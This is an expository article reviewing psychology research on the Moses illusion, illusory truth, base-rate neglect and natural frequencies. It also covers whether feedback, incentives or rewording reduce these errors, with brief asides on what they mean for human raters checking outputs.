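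To test whether people notice the wrong name but ignore it out of politeness, Reder and Kusbit gave two kinds of instructions. Under literal instructions, people had to say "can't say" to a distorted question. Under gist instructions, they had to overlook the distortion and give the intended answer, such as "two". If people were just being polite, the literal task should be easier, since it only requires reporting what they noticed. But people were faster and made fewer errors on the gist task. In the experiment that displayed one word at a time, for example, they answered 76 percent of questions correctly under gist instructions and 57 percent under literal ones.

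Speckmann and Unkelbach point out that this argument assumes people remember and follow their instructions throughout. If readers normally go by the gist, the gist task may be easier because it matches what they would do anyway. But other evidence also counts against the politeness explanation. The illusion also occurs when people mark statements true or false, and someone judging a statement has no reason to repair it for the speaker.

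Showing one word at a time also let Reder and Kusbit measure how long people spent on each word. When people missed the distortion, they spent, if anything, more time on the name than when they noticed it, which suggests that they weren't missing the distortion because they had skipped the name.

To test whether people miss distortions because they recall too little, Reder and Kusbit had them study the relevant facts before the questions. This made people faster and helped them answer more questions, but hardly helped them notice distortions. According to Büttner, people missed 31 percent of the distortions when they had studied the fact and 35 percent when they had not. So someone can read that Noah took two animals of each kind on the Ark, be asked soon afterwards how many Moses took, and still answer "two".

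Reder and Kusbit arrived at partial matching by ruling out other explanations, which works only if they considered every alternative. Experiments by Barton and Sanford (1993), which Büttner summarizes, suggest that the fit between a word and the whole scene matters as well. When asked where to bury the survivors of an accident, about 60 percent of people noticed the problem. Only 17.5 percent did when the question was about burying the injured, although injured people are also alive. The kind of accident also mattered. Depending on the wording, 26 to 46 percent noticed the problem when the survivors were in a plane crash, and 73 to 93 percent when they were in a bicycle crash. Plane crashes usually raise the question of burial, so people can overlook "survivors" as one more word about the victims. This is still a kind of partial matching, but with the situation as a whole, so most people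 can notice a false premise in one context and miss the same premise in another.

### With the right answer on the screen

Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 participants in total. Each participant answered 40 multiple-choice questions, 20 of them distorted. The choices for the Moses question were "two", "three", "can't say" and "don't know", and the researchers told participants that "can't say" was the right response to a question with no answer.

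In the first experiment, 98 students in Cologne chose the lure for an average of 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions, or 49 percent, and "can't say" for 7.88. Guessing among three options would have produced 6.67 lures, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations (Cohen's d, an effect size for which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large). This comparison is rather lenient toward the students, because they were not guessing evenly. They chose the other wrong answer, "three", only 0.62 times on average.

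Participants could have mistaken "Can't say" for "I don't know", so in the second experiment, with 200 online participants in the United States, the researchers replaced it with "This question can't be answered in this form". They also shuffled the order of the options for half of the participants, which made no significant difference. Participants chose the lure 52.6 percent of the time (d = 0.83). Ignorance explained very little of this, since the error rate only fell from 54 to 52 percent when the researchers left out every question for which a participant couldn't supply the true name afterwards.

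The last two experiments added a flat payment of €4. Some students also gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a perfect score was worth another €12.

| Payment per answer | Lure chosen, out of 20 | "Can't say" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 |
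| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 |

The table combines both experiments, which included 613 students in total. The downward trend in errors was small (d = 0.21) but statistically significant. When the experiments were analyzed separately, the trend was significant in the third (d = 0.28) but not in the fourth (d = 0.15). Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid about €4 for each error avoided.

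At the higher rate of pay, students chose the lure 1.14 fewer times on average than without payment, but they chose "can't say" only 0.38 more times and "don't know" 0.62 more times. The number of correct answers didn't rise significantly. Payment seems to have led students to skip more questions when they felt unsure, without making them much better at finding the wrong name.

### Noticing at once, or not at all

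If the illusion comes from hasty reading, people should avoid it only when they slow down. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) tested this in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* with the two-response procedure. A hundred online participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions, ten of them distorted, first within five seconds while remembering a pattern, then with unlimited time.

On the distorted questions, 20.4 percent of first answers were correct, rising to 35.9 percent after reflection. Participants who ended with at least one correct answer to these questions had, on average, been right the first time in 46.1 percent of those cases. In a second experiment, with a four-second limit and a harder pattern, 13.3 percent of first answers and 34.4 percent of final answers were correct, and the average share that had been right from the start fell to 28.1 percent. A few of the correct first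 answers may have been lucky guesses, but more than 80 percent of the wrong first answers were the lure, whereas guesses would have been spread over the options. Some people notice the wrong name within seconds, although under the tighter limit most correct answers came from reflection.

More often, people missed the name both times. They did so in 62.9 percent of cases in the first experiment and 64.2 percent in the second. They corrected their answer after seeing the same question again with unlimited time in only 16.7 and 22.5 percent of cases.

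In a third experiment, half of the 200 participants saw names that were less similar to the correct ones, such as Goliath taking the animals on the Ark or Pocahontas leaving the glass slipper at the ball. With these names, correct answers rose from 13.5 to 28.9 percent under time pressure, and from 30.1 to 47.2 percent when people had unlimited time and were told to think as deeply as possible. Even under the most favorable conditions, people got more than half of the distorted questions wrong.

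Participants were less confident when they fell for the illusion. In the first experiment, they reported 72.1 percent confidence in their quick wrong answers to distorted questions, compared with 90.3 percent in quick right answers to undistorted ones. In the second experiment, the figures were 70.7 and 87 percent. People show the same error sensitivity on the bat-and-ball problem, but the comparison is fairer here because the questions are equally easy with "Noah" or "Moses."

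Patchy knowledge could still explain part of the gap in confidence, because people who barely know the story are more likely to miss the wrong name and less likely to feel sure about the number of animals. Averaging confidence over right and wrong answers avoids this problem. Based on the figures that Beucler and colleagues report, this average was about 8 points lower on distorted questions than on undistorted ones in the first experiment, and about 9 points lower in the second. The difference is about half the original gap, but it suggests that the wrong name itself makes people less certain.

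The doubt was also stronger in people who went on to correct their answer. They had been much less confident in their first answer (d = −0.85 in the first experiment, relative to correct answers on undistorted questions). People who repeated their mistake had been only slightly less confident (d = −0.13), and this difference was no longer quite significant when the researchers left out "don't know" answers.

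### What makes the wrong name easier to see

Büttner lists several changes in presentation or instructions that reduce the illusion in experiments where people judge statements or decide whether questions are accurately phrased.

| Change | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing the false name ("It was Moses who...") instead of another part of the sentence | 34.1 percent | 9.2 percent |
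| Underlining and capitalizing the false name instead of another word | 31.7 percent | 13.5 percent |
| Using a less closely related name | 29 percent | 16 percent |
| Asking for accuracy, instead of a balance of speed and accuracy | 32.9 percent | 18.3 percent |

Only someone who knows where the error is can make the first two changes. If people then miss fewer distortions, the error rate alone doesn't show whether they have become better at telling distorted questions from sound ones or just call more questions distorted. Psychologists call the first an improvement in sensitivity and the second a shift in response bias, and they separate the two by counting false alarms, which are sound questions that people call distorted.

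In an experiment by Kamas and colleagues, people first studied the true facts. When the study sentence had "NOAH" in capitals, they later missed 24 percent of the distortions, compared with 33 percent when it had "TWO" in capitals. But they also said "can't say" to more questions that had nothing wrong with them. Capitalizing "NOAH" had mostly made them more suspicious, since their sensitivity scores did not differ significantly (0.896 for "NOAH" and 0.865 for "TWO", where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

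Kamas and colleagues improved sensitivity by capitalizing the critical name in the question, though this worked in only one of two versions of an experiment and also shifted bias. Asking a preliminary question that brought out a difference between the true and the false name improved sensitivity too. According to Büttner, this reduced errors to 30 percent, compared with 42 percent after an irrelevant question and 41 percent after one that stressed what the two names had in common. This fits partial matching, since a feature that separates Moses from Noah lowers the overlap. The most precise remedy therefore requires knowing both the false name and the true one.

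Expertise also helps people notice false premises. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked whether people still miss errors in the field they know best. According to The Conversation, biology graduate students were less likely than history graduate students to answer "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?", and the pattern reversed for questions about history. But both groups still answered some distorted questions in their own subject. Since a biologist has known the composition of water for years, better knowledge is unlikely to remove the illusion completely.

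People also catch more distortions when distortions are common, as Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion*. In the experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach and by Beucler and colleagues, half of the questions were distorted, and participants were told that some questions had no answer. A rater who checks mostly sound outputs has less reason to expect a false premise and would probably miss a larger share of them than those participants did.

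One odd remedy is to make the question harder to read. Song and Schwarz gave 32 undergraduates the Moses question in either clear black type or a gray, script-like font. Of the 17 who read the clear version, 15 answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 who read the gray one. In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua (in the Bible it was Jonah). Errors fell from 14 out of 30 with the clear print to 7 out of 30 with the harder-to-read print.

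Song and Schwarz suggest that easy reading feels like familiarity, and that people trust the first answer that comes to mind when a question feels familiar. If so, hard-to-read print should make people doubt their right answers as well as their wrong ones. They tested this with an undistorted question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, correct answers ("Switzerland") fell from 15 of 17 with easy print to 8 of 15 with hard print, the same drop as for errors on the Moses question. The fall in the second experiment, from 19 to 15 out of 30, was not significant.

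Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), a group of students at the University of California, San Diego, repeated the first experiment online in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*. They preregistered their plan and recruited 52 people. Of the 25 people who saw clear print, 23 answered "two", compared with 18 of the 26 who saw the script font (p = .04). The result is weaker than this p-value suggests, because Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about .075 for the same counts.

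Psychologists once believed that hard-to-read print also helped people solve the bat-and-ball problem and others like it, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. The Moses illusion could be different, because a reader who slows down on the right word has nearly solved the problem, whereas one who slows down on the bat-and-ball problem still has to work out the price. Across the three experiments on distorted questions, 72 percent of people made the error with clear print and 46 percent with hard-to-read print. But each person answered only one distorted question, and two of the three experiments used the same one. Showing that the effect is general would take a larger study with many questions.

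### When asking again makes things worse

Bottoms and colleagues found that people who overlooked an error in a question were more likely to give that error as an answer later, even if they had known the truth beforehand, so the usual check for knowledge can misclassify people. Someone who knew the answer was Noah, missed "Moses" and then answered "Moses" in the final test would count as ignorant, and the researchers would discard one of the clearest cases of the illusion. Studies that test knowledge only at the end therefore probably underestimate the illusion.

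In The Conversation, Fazio describes similar damage from fiction. Participants read stories that mixed true and false claims. In one story, about a summer job at a planetarium, Saturn was said to be the largest planet. On a later quiz, participants were less likely to name Jupiter and more likely to name Saturn. In one study, the researchers had tested people's knowledge two weeks earlier, and participants picked up false claims just as often when they had known the truth as when they had not.

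Two obvious remedies backfired. When Fazio and colleagues played the stories as slow recordings to give people more time to notice the errors, people repeated more of the errors on the quiz. Printing the critical information in red and telling people to pay particular attention to it also led them to repeat more errors. Asking people to act as fact-checkers and judge each sentence as they read it did help. But they caught only about 30 percent of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70 percent.

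Extra attention to a false sentence can fix it in memory if the reader doesn't recognize it as false. Repetition can also make a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is again ease of processing. A repeated statement is easier to read, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Other sources of ease have the same effect. In research that Song and Schwarz review, people were more likely to believe "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the color contrast made it easy to read, and more likely to believe "woes unite foes" than a non-rhyming version with the same meaning.

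In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. The researchers also compared two mathematical models of how people make such judgments. In the first, people search their memory and rely on how easy the statement is to process only if they find nothing. In the second, which described the data better, they sometimes rely on that ease even when they have the relevant knowledge. Repetition moved participants' ratings toward "true", but this can happen while most people still reject the claim.

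Warnings help somewhat if people understand them. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the truth effect and asked them to avoid it. In their first experiment, the warning made no significant difference. In the second, they added reminders and questions to make sure people understood the warning, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear. Payment seems to help no more here than with the Moses illusion. Speckmann's dissertation, *Attenuating Truth Effect and Moses Illusion*, includes an experiment with Unkelbach titled "Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect".

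Repetition is a problem for an invariance check, in which a rater judges the same output again after it has been reworded. Rewording may reveal a false premise by putting it in the stressed part of a sentence. But a rater who missed the premise the first time has now read it twice, and may find it more believable as a result. A second approval isn't independent of the first, and an auditor who counts it as confirmation will be too confident that the premise is true.

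## When does rewording a problem cure base-rate neglect?

Rewording a diagnostic-test problem so that its figures are counts of people reduces base-rate neglect. Many more people then solve the problem, though most still fail. Anyone who has the figures can reword them this way without knowing the answer, whereas the most effective rewordings of the Moses question require someone who already knows which word is wrong. Some other rewordings of diagnostic-test problems look just as promising but make no difference.

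### One test, written two ways

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a mammogram problem adapted from Eddy. A forty-year-old woman who goes for routine screening has a 1 percent chance of having breast cancer. If she has it, her mammogram has an 80 percent chance of being positive. If she doesn't, the chance is 9.6 percent. If her mammogram is positive, how likely is it that she has breast cancer?

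Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70 and 80 percent. The right answer is just under 8 percent.

A positive mammogram can come about in two ways: the woman has cancer and the test detects it, or she is healthy and the test is wrong. Bayes' rule works out what share of all positive results comes from the first:

P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) / [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(healthy) × P(positive | healthy)]

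The vertical bar means "given". The problem states the chance of a positive result given cancer (80 percent) and asks for the chance of cancer given a positive result. Someone who confuses the two will answer 80 percent. Calculating the correct answer takes five steps.

1. Subtract 1 percent from 100 percent to get the chance that the woman is healthy, 99 percent.
2. Multiply 1 percent by 80 percent to get the chance of cancer with a positive result, 0.8 percent.
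3. Multiply 99 percent by 9.6 percent to get the chance of a positive result without cancer, about 9.5 percent.
4. Add these to get the chance of any positive result, about 10.3 percent.
5. Divide 0.8 by 10.3 to get about 7.8 percent.

The same problem can be reworded as counts from a group of 1,000 women. Ten have breast cancer, and 8 of those test positive. The other 990 are healthy, but 95 of them also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 7.8 percent.

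Whoever wrote down "8" and "95" has already done the multiplying, so only the last two steps remain, and they involve whole numbers. These counts are called natural frequencies because a person would get them by tallying cases as they came up, one after another.

It matters that all the counts come from one population. Suppose a researcher instead examined 100 women with cancer and 100 without. About 80 of the first group and 10 of the second would test positive, which would misleadingly suggest that 80 out of 90 women with a positive result have cancer. These counts don't reflect how rare the disease is, because the researcher fixed the size of each group.

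With natural frequencies, a person can ignore the base rate and still get the right answer, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call neglect of base rates "perfectly rational" for someone who learns from such counts. So people who do better with counts may not have learned to take the base rate into account, since the new wording makes that unnecessary.

### How many people the counts help

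Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated base-rate neglect with two kinds of problem, which Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel describe in *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*. In the 1972 version, a cab is in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85 percent of the cabs are Blue and 15 percent are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness gets colors right 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 cabs, this witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41 percent, but people typically answer 80 percent. In the 1973 version, people read a short character sketch and judged whether the man was an engineer or a lawyer. Their answers hardly changed with the share of engineers in the group. People neglect the base rate in the cab problem even though it has no detailed sketch, which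 critics suspected had distracted people from the statistic in the 1973 version.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this type, each in two versions. None of the students knew Bayes' theorem. They counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid way of reaching it. Students solved 16 percent of the problems when the problems gave percentages and 46 percent when they gave counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later found that physicians given counts in four diagnostic tasks also solved 46 percent.

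The students' written work also shows how they went wrong. Of 433 answers to the percentage version, 99 were the test's hit rate (80 percent in the mammogram problem) or within five points of it. Another 30 came from subtracting the false positive rate from the hit rate, which also leaves out the base rate. Together, these methods produced 30 percent of the answers, compared with 13 percent (59 of 445) when the problem used counts. Some students instead stopped after step 2, which gives 0.8 percent for the mammogram problem. They used the base rate but forgot the healthy women who test positive. So counts reduced base-rate neglect by more than half in this experiment, but most answers were still wrong.

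Later studies were less encouraging. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, tried to reconcile twenty years of research. In their full 2017 meta-analysis, people solved about 4 percent of problems with probabilities and 24 percent with natural frequencies, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of attempts failed. The Salzburg students may have done better partly because they worked through 30 tasks in two long sessions, had to write out their reasoning, and were not marked down for slips in the final division.

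Many people fail even when they only have to add 8 to 95 and compare the result with 8, and it isn't obvious why. The number of operations may explain it. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports that Ayal and Beyth-Marom, in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, found that performance drops sharply when a problem takes more than one operation, even if each is easy. Several studies also suggest that counts help less when the question then asks for the probability that one particular person is ill.

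In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) found that stating the problem in counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

### Turning the counts back into percentages

Weber and colleagues noticed in older questionnaires that some people who received counts had converted them into probabilities before starting. To find out how common this is, they gave 180 students in Regensburg two problems, one in counts and one in probabilities, and asked them to write down their calculations. More than 80 percent of the students were training to teach mathematics. One problem was about drunk drivers who cause accidents, and the other was about heroin addiction. In the heroin problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the others. A student only has to see that 10 of the 200 people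 with needle marks are addicted, which is 5 percent.

When the problem was given in counts, 49 percent of students converted it into probabilities, while only 18 percent of those given probabilities converted them into counts. The format students worked in made a large difference to the share who got the answer right.

| Problem presented in | Student calculated with probabilities | Student calculated with counts |
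|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 13 percent correct | 53 percent correct |
| Counts | 9 percent correct | 61 percent correct |

How the experimenters presented the problem mattered much less than how the students worked on it. By these figures, students who converted the counts gave about 70 percent of the wrong answers to the count version.

Weber and colleagues explain this by the Einstellung effect, the same tendency to stick with a familiar method that may keep people from solving the bat and ball. In Luchins's classic experiment, people had to measure out water with three jars. One complicated method solved the first five problems, and most people kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution. Many failed on a problem that only the simple method could solve. German schools teach statistics mainly through probabilities, and students may also feel that counting people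 isn't proper mathematics.

But the students chose their own method, so those who calculated with counts may have understood the problem better. Mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain who used counts, although insight into the particular problem still could. Students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools solved 50 percent of the problems and the rest solved 21 percent, yet the two groups calculated with counts about equally often (32 and 35 percent). The experimenters had also phrased the question so that students could answer with either a percentage or a count. Fewer people may convert counts to percentages when asked the usual "how many out of how many?", in which case conversion would explain less of the failure in other studies.

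### Do the illusions disappear?

The effect of counts became central to a long dispute about human rationality. In "How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear" (1991), Gigerenzer argued that, on one respectable interpretation, probability theory applies to how often things happen in a class of cases and not to single events, so someone who misjudges one woman's chance of cancer hasn't broken any of its rules. He also argued that the errors largely go away when experimenters ask about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky replied in "On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions" (1996). They said they had never claimed that the errors survive every wording, and had themselves reported in 1983 that asking about frequencies reduces the error in problems like the one about Linda. They also pointed out that people make some of the same errors when they judge frequencies.

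Both sides accepted that wording matters, and the meta-analysis shows that it matters a great deal. But the meta-analysis doesn't support the claim in Gigerenzer's title. If 76 percent of people fail with natural frequencies, the format hasn't made errors disappear, even if fewer of those errors are base-rate neglect in the strict sense. The argument about single events doesn't support the claim either, because the standard count version asks how many women in a new group have cancer, which both sides would call a question about frequencies.

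Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reasonably reply that failure with percentages doesn't show that people are incapable of Bayesian reasoning. They point out that a pocket calculator would produce garbage if fed Roman numerals, even though it can multiply. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, a 2015 restatement of this position, concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim that "people generally fail to reason the Bayesian way". People do seem able to reason this way when given a suitable format, but the conclusion seems too generous about what they usually do. The same article reports that, before a short training in natural frequencies, only 21 percent of 160 gynecologists drew the right conclusion about a positive mammogram from conditional probabilities.

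The later data support Kahneman and Tversky's view that the error is real and Gigerenzer's view that it does not reveal a fixed defect of the mind. They give less support to each side's explanation. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, which fits the engineers and lawyers problem well. It fits the mammogram problem less well, because the Salzburg students' notes show several different faulty calculations.

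Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that the mind evolved to handle counts, since people and other animals met events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages. The rival nested sets account holds that counts help only because they make it easy to see which group is part of which, so anything else that shows the groups clearly should help as much. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review the evidence in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. In the meta-analysis, adding a diagram to probabilities raised success from 4 to 26 percent, about as much as switching to counts did. Adding a diagram to counts raised success from 24 to 47 percent. If the mind were specially suited to countable things, lifelike icons should also work better than abstract ones, but two experiments found no sign that they do.

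The Salzburg data contain a similar hint. Success rose from 16 to 28 percent, without any counts, when one version stated directly that 10.3 percent of women test positive and that 0.8 percent both have cancer and test positive. Counts sometimes work less well than probabilities. *How general is the natural frequency effect* examines the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people did better with probabilities in three of the five forms tested, because the probability versions already displayed the answer, while people given counts had to work it out themselves.

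Most of these results can be explained more simply by the fact that people do better when some of the steps are already done for them or the remaining ones are easy to see. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made a similar point about computation in 1995, and they have argued that their critics borrowed it. The evolutionary explanation may also be true, but it isn't needed to explain these experiments.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

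Outside the laboratory, people usually see more than one case. A physician who thinks most women with a positive mammogram have cancer will meet many who turn out not to have it. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether such experience corrects the error.

One experiment used the numbers from the cab problem with a more neutral story. Out of 100 projects, 15 are successes and 85 are failures. The computer picks one at random and tests it, and the test is right 80 percent of the time. The participants, 64 students with $25 at stake, stated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive and if it was negative. The correct answers are 41 and 4 percent. Someone who ignores the base rate completely will say 80 and 20. The participants then learned the test result and whether the project had succeeded. They did this for 200 rounds with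 the same probabilities, while a list on the screen recorded every past outcome.

In the first round, 56 percent of participants gave exactly 80 and 20, and fewer than 5 percent gave the correct pair. The average answer for a positive test was 64 percent. After 200 rounds the average had fallen only to 54 percent, so the average participant still thought that a project with a positive test was more likely to succeed than fail. By then a typical participant had seen about 59 positive tests. About 24 of those projects would have succeeded, but someone who believed the chance of success was 80 percent should have expected 47.

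Esponda and colleagues tested whether 200 rounds were too few, or the outcomes too hard to track, by having another 64 students do the same task without being told the share of successes or the accuracy of the test. These students had no base rate to neglect, so they began by guessing, and their average answer ended at 46 percent. That was clearly closer to the truth than the answers of students who had been given the figures, so knowing the figures had made people worse at learning from experience.

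Almost all of the difference came from the students who had begun with 80 and 20. The rest of the informed group ended up about where the comparison group did. Although the average was 54 percent, roughly a third of the informed students were still close to complete neglect by the last round, and another third were close to the frequencies they had seen.

### Sure of the answer, so not looking

Esponda and colleagues think the trouble starts with a wrong mental model of the problem, one that leaves out something important. A student who sees "80 percent accurate" and concludes that a positive test means an 80 percent chance of success is confident because the answer seems complete. That confidence slows learning because the student pays less attention to new outcomes and gives them less weight. Members of the comparison group know they are guessing, so they pay attention to the outcomes.

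Further groups let the researchers test parts of this account.

| What participants had | Average answer for a positive test after 200 rounds (correct: 41) |
|---|---|
| The figures and round-by-round feedback | 54 |
| No figures, round-by-round feedback | 46 |
| The figures, and a message after round one if their answer was wrong | 43 |
| The figures and summarized feedback | 44 |
| No figures, summarized feedback | 41 |

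The message after round one told people only that their answer was incorrect, and it brought even those who had started at 80 and 20 close to the truth. It probably worked better than the similar hint on the bat-and-ball problem because once these students doubted their reasoning, they could read the answer off the outcomes instead.

To measure attention, the researchers let other participants lock in their answers for all remaining rounds whenever they liked, though doing so didn't let them leave early. Half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 94 percent of those who didn't. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it appears, because informed students who had not started at 80 and 20 stopped about as early as those who had. Esponda and colleagues suggest that the students who had not started there stopped for a better reason, since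 someone who knows the figures and uses them sensibly needs fewer outcomes to get close to the answer.

In the summarized version, a table showed how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred so far, and the percentage of successes after each test result. Every 20 rounds, participants had to type these percentages back in. This nearly removed the neglect, although 8 percent of people still gave 80 and 20 in both the first round and the last. The table presents natural frequencies, but it also shows a close estimate of the correct answer, so the help it gives is more like disclosing the answer than rewording the problem.

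A small model helps to separate confidence from inattention. It treats a person's first answer as if it rested on some number of imaginary past cases, η, and assumes that the person takes in only a fraction σ of the n real ones. If p₀ is the first answer and f the frequency in the real cases, the later answer is

(η × p₀ + σ × n × f) / (η + σ × n)

For positive tests, Esponda and colleagues estimate confidence in the first answer (η) at 4.2 for people who knew the figures and 2.2 for the comparison group, who didn't. They estimate attentiveness (σ) at 0.10 and 0.18. With a first answer of 64 percent and 59 positive tests, the formula gives about 51 percent for the informed group. It would give about 47 percent if they had been as attentive as the comparison group, and about 45 percent if they had also been as unsure. In their own analysis, the researchers find that confidence and inattention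 matter about equally, but this result depends on their assumption that people who see summarized feedback take in all of it.

The account should also apply to errors unrelated to base rates, and Esponda and colleagues tested this with a voting problem. A participant and a computer each vote for one of two options. Option 1 pays $6. Option 2 pays either $10 or nothing, but it takes effect only if both vote for it, and the computer votes for it only when it pays $10. Voting for option 2 is therefore the better choice, because it earns either $10 or $6. People who overlook this think they are choosing between a safe option and a risky one, where neither choice is wrong. After 99 rounds with feedback, 57 percent of those who knew the amounts and the computer's rule voted for option 2, compared with 75 percent of those who didn't. When the researchers made the description of the same options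 deliberately convoluted, people were less confident, and 70 percent ended up voting for option 2. Making a problem harder to follow can therefore help people learn if it keeps them from becoming sure too early.

*Sticky Models* (Grass, Schirmer and Siemers, 2025) reports something similar. Participants first studied data in which one variable seemed to predict success. They then saw the full data, where that variable made no difference once they took a second one into account. They still rated its effect about 50 percent higher than people who had started with the second variable. Only those who spent relatively little time on the full data showed this carry-over. The researchers did not assign anyone to hurry, so the link with effort is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people stop looking when they think they already understand.

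Some people did learn more from experience than the answer to one problem. At the end of the main experiment, after summarized feedback had brought nearly everyone close to the right answers, both groups got a new problem with 95 percent successes and a test that was 85 percent accurate. Among those who had known the figures from the start, 25 percent neglected the base rate, compared with 47 percent of the others. Still, their average answer for a negative test was 41 percent, when the correct answer was 77 percent.

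### Rewordings that change nothing

Base-rate neglect depends on how a problem is presented, but someone trying to expose it by rewording the problem could easily choose a rewording that doesn't work. Changing what the problem is about is unlikely to help. The 15 Salzburg problems included ones about cabs, HIV tests, school admissions and children who carry heavy books, and the usual percentage version had the lowest success rate in every one.

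Changing a statement about one person into a statement about a group did not help when Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested it in a second study. They compared wordings such as "the probability is 80 percent that she will test positive" and "80 percent of women with breast cancer test positive." The 15 students, who worked on 72 tasks each, reasoned correctly in 66 of 540 tasks with the first wording and 60 of 540 with the second. Both wordings give the same percentages, so they require the same calculation.

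Experiencing only the base rate doesn't seem to work either. In a 1982 study that Esponda and colleagues describe, Christensen-Szalanski and Beach told people how reliable a test was, then showed them 100 cases that revealed only how common the condition was. These people still failed to use the base rate, while others who had seen the condition and the test result together did use it. Even with raw counts, some participants in *Sticky Models* looked only at the number of successes and not at how many projects had been tried, which is another way to neglect a base rate.

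A rater who answers "80 percent" to the probability wording will probably answer "80 percent" again when the same figures describe a group of women or a fleet of cabs. An invariance check that changes only the subject of the problem would therefore find consistent answers and miss the error. To expose it, the check would have to present the problem as counts from a single population, a diagram of the groups or a table of past outcomes, and most raters might still get the new version wrong.

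## Do explanations, money or discussion remove these errors?

Researchers have also kept the wording of the problem the same and offered people money to try harder, explained the method to them, or let them argue with one another. Money made people work longer but not much more accurately. Explanations and arguments improved accuracy far more, but they usually depended on somebody already knowing the answer.

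### A month's income for a right answer

Economists have often suspected that people make these errors in experiments because little is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the research budget could pay for very large bonuses. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee. The researchers then offered a bonus, randomly set at 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130), for a correct answer on a different task. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

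The students worked on four kinds of problem. One kind consisted of two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the bat-and-ball problem and one about nurses: if 5 nurses take 5 minutes to measure the blood pressure of 5 patients, how long do 10 nurses take for 10 patients? (The answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting wrong answer is 10.) The base-rate problems were about mammograms and car accidents, and gave the figures either as percentages or as counts with a diagram.

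The third kind was the Wason selection task, a logic test with four cards. In one version, the cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and a friend says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. People have to turn over only the cards that could prove the friend wrong, the 8 and the brown card. Many choose the green card, although nothing on its back could prove the friend wrong. In a more familiar version, people decide which drinkers in a bar to check for being under age.

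| Task | Seconds per question, small and large bonus | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 and 213 | 38 percent | +9.9 points |
| Base rates in percentages | 303 and 445 | 11 percent | −2.7 points |
| Base rates in counts, with a diagram | 369 and 560 | 25 percent | +7.5 points |
| Wason task with numbers and colors | 175 and 227 | 19 percent | −4.8 points |
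| Wason task in a bar | 106 and 135 | 59 percent | +2.8 points |

The fourth kind tested anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates toward it. The large bonus made no difference there either, although students spent about a quarter longer on each estimate.

Across all the tasks, the large bonus raised the time students spent by 39 percent, so they evidently believed the bonus was real and tried harder. Yet only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. For the base-rate problem in percentages, the data rule out a gain of more than 4 points. For the version with counts, the true gain could be as large as 18 points, so money may help somewhat once the format has made a problem easier.

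Among students offered the same bonus, spending an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. Enke and colleagues conclude that people mostly lack "the right way of looking at the problem", which effort alone doesn't easily supply. They think the Cognitive Reflection Test is the exception because people can disprove its tempting wrong answers without finding a new way to see the problem. But about half the students still got the two problems from this test wrong with a month's income at stake.

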